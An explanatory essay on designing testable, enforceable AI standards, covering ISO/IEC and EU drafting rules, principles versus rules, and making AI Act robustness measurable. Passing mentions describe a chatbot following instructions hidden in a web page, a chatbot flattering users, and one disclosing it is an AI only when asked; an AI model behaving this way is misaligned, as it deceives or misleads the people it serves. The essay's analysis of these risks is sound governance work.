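# Designing AI standards that can be tested and enforced, and keeping them up to date

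## What an AI standard is and how one is made

An AI standard is a published document that sets out what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, has to do to count as safe, fair, robust or accountable. Some standards contain test methods with numerical limits. Others describe how a company should organise its work, and many contain only advice. Engineers have long relied on standards for products like pressure vessels and electrical connectors. Governments now want them for AI because legislators seldom have the time or expertise to work out how to check a diagnostic tool for errors or a hiring tool for bias.

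AI standards have so far helped only unevenly. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, drew on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and found vague instructions, weak enforcement and drafting cycles that lag behind the technology. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### One value in four forms

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its developers expected. As an example, the table gives invented but typical wording for robustness as a principle, a guideline, a standard and a law.

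| Form | Robustness in that form | Usual source | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | "AI systems should be robust." | Governments, international organisations, companies | Criticism at most |
| Guideline | "Developers should try the system on noisy and unfamiliar inputs before release, and should record the results." | Public agencies, standards bodies, industry groups | No direct penalty |
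| Standard | "With the noise in Annex A added to the test images, the system's error rate shall not rise by more than 3 percentage points." | Standards bodies | The developer cannot claim to conform |
| Law | "No provider may sell a high-risk AI system that lacks an appropriate level of robustness." | Legislatures and regulators | Fines or a sales ban |

Only the clause from the standard is specific enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing and apply the same limit. The law is the only one of the three that carries penalties, but it is nearly as vague as the principle.

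In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets out required outcomes and processes but not how to design a system that meets them. Without standards, they argue, every provider would have to devise its own way of proving adequacy. A standard is not binding by itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, state in their joint drafting rules that an obligation to follow a standard can come only from outside it, for example from a law or contract that refers to it (ISO/IEC, 2021). The EU links standards to the law through a "presumption of conformity", under which a provider that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

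Guidelines and standards overlap more than the table suggests. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document for repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus, and they allow it to consist of guidelines. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, gives the example of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management made up of advice on what managers "should" consider, so readers have to check a document's verbs to find out what it requires.

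### Shall, should and may

"Shall" marks a requirement that anyone claiming to conform has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ISO and IEC keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* contains much the same convention. The choice of verb matters because a system whose error rate rises by 20 points would still conform if the noise clause above used "should not" instead of "shall not".

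ISO and IEC also require every "shall" statement to contain objectively verifiable criteria, so drafters may not write "sufficiently strong". They may specify a product's reliability or lifetime only if a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. In an AI standard, these rules would exclude "appropriately robust", and arguably any clause about failures so rare that they show up only after years of use.

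Standards also separate normative from informative text. Normative text sets the scope and contains the provisions, which include recommendations and permissions as well as requirements. Informative text gives background or explanation to help the reader. An annex can be either, and its heading shows which. If the drafters of the noise clause had moved the 3-point limit to an informative annex, a developer could disregard it and still claim conformity.

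An entire document can be informative. A "technical report" from ISO and IEC cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, is a technical report, so it has no requirements for a developer to conform to. Schiff nonetheless classes it with technical system standards and sees performance-related expectations in it.

Ignoring the non-binding parts of a standard can still be risky. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warned that a judge or a contractual partner might expect a company to have known and followed these parts. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if not, to consider leaving it out.

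### What a requirement can cover

A process requirement covers what the organisation does, such as "the provider shall keep a register of known risks". A performance requirement covers how the system behaves under test, as the noise clause does. ISO/IEC tell drafters to prefer performance requirements wherever possible. In their example, requiring a table to have four wooden legs fixes the design, while requiring it to pass stability and strength tests leaves the maker free to find a better one. Standards usually leave out manufacturing rules too, though pressure vessels are an exception because their manufacturing process can need inspection.

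Even so, several prominent AI documents are mainly about process, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Schiff describes the trade-off. An auditor can verify a process fairly easily, but the audit may become a box-ticking exercise. A performance target lets developers choose their methods, but it can be hard to audit and easy to game. The pressure-vessel exception is perhaps the best precedent for the process approach, since someone has to examine how the maker works when testing the finished product cannot reveal the dangerous flaw.

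Standards also differ in breadth. A horizontal standard applies to AI in every sector, while a sector standard covers one use, such as medical devices. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards cannot set meaningful limits, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that a horizontal standard define families of tests and that sector standards set the limits. A clinical standard would set the minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and a rail standard could use the same tests with quite different limits. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, starts from a concern with economic growth and also expects standards to vary by industry. He would have each standard judge acceptable risk against what happens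 without the AI, rather than against zero risk.

Somebody has to show that the product or organisation meets each requirement, through a procedure called conformity assessment. EU product law offers several routes, from internal control, in which the provider checks its own work, to full quality assurance with an outside assessor. The evidence is test reports for performance requirements and records for process requirements.

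### Who writes them

ISO and IEC do their joint work on AI in a subcommittee called SC 42. According to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 first met in April 2018, and its programme ranges from terminology and data to trustworthiness and testing. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Only national standards bodies can vote, but outside groups can obtain liaison status. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the benchmarking consortium MLCommons among the groups with this status, and these three may comment on drafts and send experts to working groups.

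CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee is JTC 21. It may adopt SC 42's standards, but according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, it also has the task of underpinning EU legislation, policies and values, which SC 42 does not. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. National delegations prepare the drafts, and the Council of the European Union notes that a special task group works to include all relevant stakeholders.

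The openness of the process remains contentious. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC departed from their usual method by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). In late November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU bodies, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

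NIST is a federal agency, not a committee of national delegations. Its risk framework is voluntary. It also tests products itself, and has measured the accuracy of commercial face recognition since 2002. In China, a national committee known as TC260 writes cybersecurity standards and has extended that work to generative AI. IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes several kinds of documents. Schiff classifies its *Ethically Aligned Design* as a set of principles, IEEE 7010 as a process standard and CertifAIEd as a certification scheme.

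Reading these standards can be expensive. NTIA found that buying all the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards that respondents to its consultation cited would cost more than $1,700.

### From proposal to periodic review

The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC procedural rules sets out the usual route to a standard. It starts with a proposal, often from a national body. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have signed up for active work in it, normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, have to nominate experts.

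Those experts form or join a working group and write a draft. The committee then circulates the draft to the national bodies for at least eight weeks of comments, and may go through several versions until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the working group already agrees. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group of stakeholders. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but the objector has no veto.

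The next stage is the public enquiry, in which national bodies consult interested parties in their own countries and vote within 12 weeks. JTC 21 also has an enquiry stage, which the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached in May 2026. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 24 participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because a third of all votes are negative. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the negative votes fall to 8 out of 34, or about 24%, and the draft passes.

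If the enquiry led to technical changes, a final six-week vote follows under the same thresholds. The standard is published within another six weeks. It carries a "stability date", which is at most five years away for a first edition. The committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard before that date. Each confirmation can add up to 12 years.

ISO and IEC offer documents with simpler approval procedures for subjects that are urgent or still changing. A technical specification can contain requirements and needs no public enquiry, but two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

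A European standard written to support a law goes through extra steps. The Commission first issues a formal request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. The drafters add an annex that maps each requirement to a provision, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the standard again before deciding whether to cite it.

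### Testable, binding and current

A document is testable if independent assessors could check compliance and reach the same answer. It is binding if a court, a regulator or a contractual partner can impose consequences for ignoring it. It is current if it fits the systems now in use and the best methods now known for examining them.

A standard can be testable without being enforceable or up to date. For example, a voluntary specification from 2018 that no law refers to might require an image classifier to label 90% of a fixed set of blurred photographs correctly. Any laboratory could still run that test, but it would be useless for judging a chatbot that follows instructions hidden in a web page.

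If the AI Act had passed as the Commission proposed it in 2021, it would have been binding but neither testable nor up to date. Its legal duties for providers were too general for any laboratory to test without further standards. It also had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which were the most widely discussed AI systems by the time the law passed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists that chapter among the changes that the Parliament and the Council made before adoption.

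A technical report surveying this year's methods for attacking language models would be current. But ISO/IEC rules do not allow technical reports to contain requirements, so it would include nothing that could be tested or that a law could enforce.

It is hard to make a single standard testable, enforceable and easy to keep up to date. NTIA observes that a standard is easier to update if it specifies how to measure risk but sets no limit on it, but that the public then cannot take compliance as a sign that the risk is acceptable. Similarly, if a law refers to one dated edition of a standard, the limits in that edition remain legally binding even after the committee has replaced them.

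## Why statements of principle are hard to enforce, and what can be said for them

A committee can avoid setting limits that soon look outdated by stating general principles instead. Most of the AI ethics documents that governments, companies and professional bodies issued in the late 2010s did this. They listed values such as fairness and transparency and left readers to work out what these values required in practice. Critics have since argued that such statements change very little. This criticism is strong where the principles are voluntary, but much weaker where a regulator or court has the power to interpret them.

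### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. They found eleven recurring values, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

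The issuers disagreed about what each value means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice, so there was less consensus than the counts suggest. On transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limitations or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, gathering larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias may leave individuals with less control over their own data.

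Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, attributes the disagreement to fairness and dignity being what philosophers call "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways according to their political and moral beliefs. Suppose a bank's model predicts perfectly which loan applicants would repay and approves only them, which means 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The model is fair if fairness means treating everyone who would repay alike, but unfair if it means approving both groups at the same rate. People who hold either view could have signed the same principle. In Mittelstadt's view, the signatories have compromised on wording and postponed the real dispute until somebody has to build a system.

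### The comparison with medicine

Many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Those four have shaped how doctors work, but Mittelstadt argues that medicine supports its principles in four ways that AI development does not.

Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and owe each patient a fiduciary duty to put that patient's interests first, whereas developers in a company owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine has also spent a long time working out what good conduct means. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, and the Nazi human experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history.

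Hospitals turn principles into daily practice through ethics committees, accreditation and institutional policies, so doctors seldom have to work out a treatment from a principle such as "do good". Mittelstadt found no proven method for doing the same in AI development. A negligent doctor can also face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, whereas the main professional bodies in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can at most expel a member, who can usually go on working as before. O'Hara (2026) writes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is "no legal demand to be ethical".

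A legislature could supply some of what is missing. Mittelstadt himself says that a principled approach would count as successful if it led to regulation giving developers clear duties towards users. He also suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as police facial recognition.

### Cheap promises and delayed laws

Mittelstadt writes that signing a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can improve their reputation immediately. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "isolated" he means that ethics otherwise gets little attention in companies and computing courses, and by "toothless" that nobody faces consequences for breaking a principle. One of his examples is the advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed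 the company's projects against its AI principles but could not have stopped any of them.

Munn also argues that published principles help companies put off legislation, but this claim is hard to test. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its principles in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU passed it in 2024. The principles did not prevent a law, but these dates cannot show whether it would have come sooner without them.

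He also complains that work on principles diverts money and people from more useful activities such as auditing. The two do not clearly compete, since several of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed recommended audits.

### Little help for engineers

To turn "fair" into a design requirement, somebody has to choose a meaning that suits the product and decide how to build it in. Mittelstadt points out that each choice needs its own justification, because wide agreement on the principle does not carry over to the details. Engineers often seem not to do this work. Munn cites interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues held at five companies developing AI. All the participants said that ethics was important, and all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. The sample is small, but it at least shows that people can sincerely endorse a principle without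 acting on it.

Software makers and consultants have tried to fill the gap with tools. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which listed 938 of them in July 2025. Tools for transparency were the most common, followed by those for fairness and robustness. Far fewer addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Only 24 were trust or quality marks, which label a system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. These marks mostly covered the testing and monitoring of finished systems rather than design or data collection.

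The catalogue lists which tools exist but gives little indication of how well they work or how many people use them. Even with a good tool for measuring bias, an engineer would not know how much bias is too much.

### Do codes and commitments change behaviour?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short ethical scenarios. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics. NC State (2018), the researchers' university, reported no significant difference between these participants' answers and the others'.

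News stories may have influenced participants. Those who knew of a story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software engineering research. That comparison used a very small sample, and people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The main result cannot rule out a modest effect. Suppose half of the 168 participants saw the code, and people were about evenly divided on a yes-or-no scenario. If the code shifted answers by 10 percentage points, a comparison on that scenario alone would miss the shift about three times in four. Combining all 11 scenarios would make the shift easier to detect. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, when nobody was going to enforce the code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professional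 codes which suggests that enforcement matters. The mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

Companies' promises to governments are more specific than most codes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the first of these companies made in July 2023. The commitments did not define what counted as doing enough, so the researchers turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no indicator and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

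The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run or modify a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores may understate compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. The commitment to protect model weights also made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. But the scores may exaggerate what the commitments achieved, because companies earned points for things they would have done anyway.

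A more basic flaw in the drafting was that, read literally, the commitments did not cover models already on sale. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then released, and the version for companies that joined in September applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House also set up no way to monitor what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

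### What a principle can do that a rule cannot

Most of this evidence concerns principles that nobody enforces, but a vague norm can be legally binding. British financial firms, for example, have to show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this example in studying how to regulate the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and sets out what a regulator gains and loses by writing law as principles.

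The main advantage of principles is that they cover cases the drafters did not foresee. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour allows a driver to do 69 in thick fog, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed does not. Similarly, a general duty to make systems robust would apply to chatbots, but a limit written for image classifiers would not. Legislators therefore have to revise principles less often. They can also adopt a principle before anybody knows which safety measures work best, leaving developers free to find out.

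Schuett and colleagues add that precise rules encourage companies to tick boxes and look for loopholes. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars polluted less during official emissions tests than on the road. A duty to keep pollution low in ordinary driving would have been harder to satisfy with that trick.

Munn, by contrast, thinks vagueness makes box-ticking easier, because a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed and then claim to have complied. The two views are compatible because in Munn's examples the company assesses itself, while Schuett and colleagues have in mind a regulator that can reject the company's interpretation.

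American nuclear regulation has moved towards principles, but it is a weak precedent for AI. Regulators at first imposed detailed requirements on power plants. These proved burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied more on principles. But Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators have no such advantage.

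### Counting the cost

Legal theorists call a vague norm such as "drive at a reasonable speed" a "standard", which is different from the technical standards that ISO publishes. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from these vague norms by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a vague norm requires afterwards.

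Rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to investigate the problem first. Vague norms take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the norm requires and an adjudicator then has to do so again. Kaplow treats a norm's complexity as separate from its vagueness. Comparing a speed limit with a sensible judge is therefore a little unfair to rules, because lawmakers could write a more detailed rule with a lower limit for fog.

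A simple formula captures the trade-off between these costs. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, and let a vague norm cost *V* to write and *v* each time. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of uses, *n*, satisfies

*n* > (*R* − *V*) / (*v* − *r*).

Suppose a precise rule on the accuracy of hiring tools would cost €2 million to research and write, and a general duty of accuracy would cost €200,000. For each tool, the provider and the regulator would together spend €10,000 applying the rule, or €100,000 working out what the general duty requires. The precise rule costs €1.8 million more to write but saves €90,000 per tool, so it breaks even at 20 tools.

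Even in a busy market, a rule can cost more than a general duty if it goes out of date quickly. If 15 new tools come onto the market each year and the rule stays valid for four years, people will apply it 60 times. The rule then costs €2.6 million in total, against €6.2 million for the duty. If the technology changes so fast that the rule lasts only one year, it costs €2.15 million for 15 tools, against €1.7 million for the duty.

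This calculation leaves out the harm. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer who cannot tell how much "robust" requires may do too little. A court's later explanation of the word will help the next developer, but it won't help people who have already been harmed if the harm is irreversible.

### When to move from principles to rules

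Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and would decide separately how specific each requirement should be. A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk well, if it is clear what behaviour would reduce the risk, if companies need legal certainty, and if companies' interests diverge from the public's. Who should fill in the details depends on expertise, incentives, how often the details need updating, and whether a higher authority can supervise the work.

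In 2024, Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to several safety practices. They would keep the duties to test models for dangerous capabilities and to have a safety framework fairly abstract for now. In one survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98% agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities. But Schuett and colleagues thought this testing still relied more on skill and judgment than on established methods, and that each company knew best how to bring out the hidden abilities of its own models. Reporting duties could be quite specific straight away, because regulators know roughly what information they need and companies may have commercial reasons to withhold it.

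Overall, they advise starting mainly with binding principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers interpret them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law would probably become more rule-based over time.

This advice depends heavily on the oversight. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, because it is often easier to find flaws in a safety argument than to write a good rule. But a regulator with too few staff to do either would leave companies to interpret their own duties, much as they did with the White House commitments. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which by their own test calls for either specific rules or considerable oversight. Schuett and colleagues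 accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

### A decision rule for drafters

Drafters can combine Kaplow's costs with these questions by looking at measurement, frequency and severity.

Drafters need a good test before they set a pass mark, because a pass mark on a poor test only looks precise. They can ask whether two independent laboratories would get similar results for the same system, and whether there is evidence that bad results are associated with real harm. If either answer is no, it is too early for a pass mark, but drafters can still write precise rules about things that are easy to check, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

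Frequency here means how many times people will apply the rule before it needs rewriting. If that number is above the break-even point, a precise rule is worth writing. Severity can justify a precise rule even below that point. It also affects timing, since somebody should check for irreversible harm before the system's release. The table applies this reasoning to illustrative cases.

| Is there a good test? | Frequency and severity | Suitable form | Possible example |
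|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Frequent | Precise rule with a pass mark | Face recognition errors at border gates |
| Yes | Rare but severe | Precise rule, checked before release | Failure of the emergency stop on a surgical robot |
| Yes | Rare and mild | Principle, enforced after complaints | Wrong dates in a museum's audio guide |
| Not yet | Frequent but mild | Principle, with precise duties to record and report | A chatbot that flatters its users |
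| Not yet | Severe, even if rare | Principle, with outside review before release and precise duties to report and give access | A model that might help someone make a biological weapon |

The drafter should also write down what would move a risk to another row. For example, a committee could agree to start work on a pass mark for flattery once three laboratories had tested the same ten chatbots and ranked them in nearly the same order.

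The last row works only if someone competent can do the review. Otherwise, a crude rule based on something easy to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, may protect the public better than a principle that only the developer interprets, even though the rule will catch some harmless models.

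## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

Drafters who have decided that a risk deserves a precise rule usually start from a single word, such as "robust" or "safe", and need to end with a clause on which two independent assessors would agree. This takes six steps: naming the value, defining the construct (the abstract property the test should capture) for one use, listing observable signs of it, choosing a metric, specifying the test conditions, and stating what evidence to keep.

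### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article. Six concern AI-specific sources of risk (such as poisoned training data), one concerns process and one concerns documentation. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the article sets objectives without giving metrics or acceptable limits.

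Suppose two laboratories test a tool that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. One adds random noise to the images, and the share of tuberculosis cases the tool catches falls from 92% to 91%. The other uses images from a different hospital, and the share falls to 78%. The first laboratory could reasonably pass the tool and the second fail it, because Article 15 does not specify which test to run. The phrase "as resilient as possible" is even harder to check, because an assessor would need to know how resilient a better design could have been.

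Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) note in *COMPL-AI Framework* that legislators leave judges room for discretion. Legislators also acknowledge in the Act that measurement methods are lacking, and they task the Commission with encouraging their development. Existing technical documents don't resolve the vagueness. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, but no laboratory could test every circumstance.

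### The six steps, applied to robustness

Naming the value settles which harm the clause should prevent. Calling an X-ray tool "trustworthy" might mean that it is accurate, secure or fair to different groups of patients. Drafters who skip this step tend to combine several values in one score, so a good result on one makes up for a bad result on another.

Defining the construct is the hardest step for robustness, because in Tamponi and colleagues' account no system is simply robust. A drafter has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system should withstand, and in what setting. One way to write this down is

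*P*₀ − *P*_d ≤ *t*,

where *P*₀ is performance under normal conditions, *P*_d is performance under disturbance *d*, and *t* is the largest acceptable loss. "The system shall be robust" leaves all of these undefined.

The right measure of performance depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is suitable, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop trying to detect theft may prefer a system with high recall, meaning that it misses few thieves, even if it raises some false alarms. The disturbances a system should withstand also depend on its use. Some arise naturally, such as blur, bad weather or a new group of patients, while others are attacks designed to mislead the system. Protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting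 the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues say that the use case, the data and the type of model narrow the choice of robustness test. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. The first, on kidney cancer, tested its networks against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. If a standard only required medical image classifiers to be robust, a provider could run whichever kind of test its product was more likely to pass.

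The tuberculosis study also shows that a test can easily change two things at once. The Shenzhen data contained confirmed cases of tuberculosis, while the American data contained features associated with the disease. A drop in the score could therefore come from the different labels, the different patients, or both.

The next step is to list signs that an assessor can see or count. For the X-ray tool, one sign is that it flags an image from a patient with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Without such a list, two assessors who accept the same definition could still look for different things. One might count flagged patients while the other examines which parts of the image influenced the network. In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a specification from the German engineering association VDE, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) warn, as Mittelstadt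 does, that nobody can simply deduce the signs from the value.

A poor metric can hide the failure that a clause is meant to catch. Both medical studies used AUROC, the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose the tool flags every image that scores above 0.5, and a new hospital's darker images lower all the scores by 0.2. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But the tool now misses every diseased patient whose image would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. A clause on robustness in clinical use should instead require testing what share of diseased patients the tool flags at the cut-off doctors use.

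The test conditions include the data, the type and strength of the disturbance, the software version and the number of runs. If drafters leave them out, a provider can test a carefully tuned version that no customer receives. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so demanding identical results is unrealistic. Bisconti and Galisai propose counting a test as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random seeds to get a baseline, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results change.

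The last part is the evidence, because without records nobody can establish after an accident whether the version that passed the tests was the version on sale. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a packaged test environment in which outsiders can rerun the tests. A draft standard on generative AI that the IEEE Standards Association (2026) has authorised lists versioned evaluation sets, model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits) and trace logs.

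The drafters can then check that the test measures what it claims to measure, and only after that should they set the limit *t*.

### Combining types of requirement and layers of standards

The six steps produce a performance requirement, which is rarely enough on its own. A provider could pass with version 3 of its X-ray tool and then sell version 4 without testing it. A process requirement alone is weaker, because a provider could faithfully follow a procedure for testing unfamiliar images and still sell a tool that fails the test every time. A sensible standard would set a performance limit and require the provider to repeat the test after specified changes. Where nobody yet knows what the limit should be, Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require a staged release, in which the provider gradually gives more users access to the system and watches for early signs of harm.

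The proposal is to put the tests in a horizontal standard and the limits in sector standards, and to link the two with "hooks", places in the horizontal standard where a sector standard can insert its own operating conditions and limits. The horizontal standard would also contain the process duties and the format of the evidence. In the proposal's sketch for medical triage, the sector standard states the range of prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) over which the tool must reach its minimum sensitivity and specificity. It also requires the tool's confidence estimates to remain accurate across demographic groups.

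This arrangement lets laboratories reuse tools and expertise across sectors, and a provider in two sectors would face only one family of methods. Its main weakness is that somebody has to write the second layer. Bisconti and Galisai also see a risk that the sector authority and the digital technology authority will each assume the other is checking something.

The European Commission has given mixed guidance on sector standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, its research centre wants a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but also wants the horizontal ones to be prescriptive enough to apply directly. They consider this hardly feasible. In its formal request to the standards bodies, the Commission is more flexible. It allows specifications for particular uses and asks for at least a range of technical options. Tamponi and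 colleagues propose layers much like Bisconti and Galisai's, plus a catalogue of likely disturbances for each domain and a repository of methods that committees could update.

The planned European framework on AI trustworthiness may leave much of this work to its users. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project summary from the German standards body, describes high-level horizontal requirements and a method for adapting them to specific domains. The layered approach is convincing, but without the sector layer, a horizontal standard would help the two X-ray laboratories little more than Article 15 did.

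### Mapping the AI Act to benchmarks

Guldimann and colleagues tried to make the AI Act measurable for large language models. They grouped the Act's legal requirements under six ethical principles from its preamble, translated those requirements into technical ones, and matched these to existing benchmarks. To test robustness, for example, they added spelling errors, dialect and paraphrases to exam questions and measured how much a model's score changed. They ran up to 23 benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1, on 12 models from 2024 and earlier.

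Overall scores ranged only from 0.72 to 0.84, which hid much larger differences. On technical robustness and safety, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.83 and Mistral-7B scored 0.40. The overall score is a simple average that includes privacy and data governance, where every model got 0.99 or 1.00. Those scores were so high partly because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of the models, so all of them scored 1 on protecting personal data.

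Some requirements could not be mapped at all. The principle of human oversight concerns how people use a system, so it produced no technical requirement for the model itself. Guldimann and colleagues found no clear definition or benchmark for corrigibility, which in the Act refers to how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They also found no adequate tools for measuring how well a language model explains its outputs. For the related requirement of interpretability, they instead measured whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful, but a model can meet that standard perfectly and still be impossible to interpret.

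Even the requirements that were easier to turn into tests lost some of their meaning. The Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The benchmark tests this with 74 questions about whether the model is human, and measures how often the model correctly denies it. A chatbot that disclosed it was an AI only when asked could get full marks, although a user who didn't ask might never find out.

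COMPL-AI is still valuable because its makers had to commit to particular measurements, which others can now criticise. But it has no pass marks, so a score of 0.40 does not establish a breach. It also covers general-purpose models in isolation and therefore cannot define a construct for one particular use. A hospital, for example, could learn little from a model's handling of misspelt exam questions about how it would respond to a frightened patient.

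### Assessments made to measure

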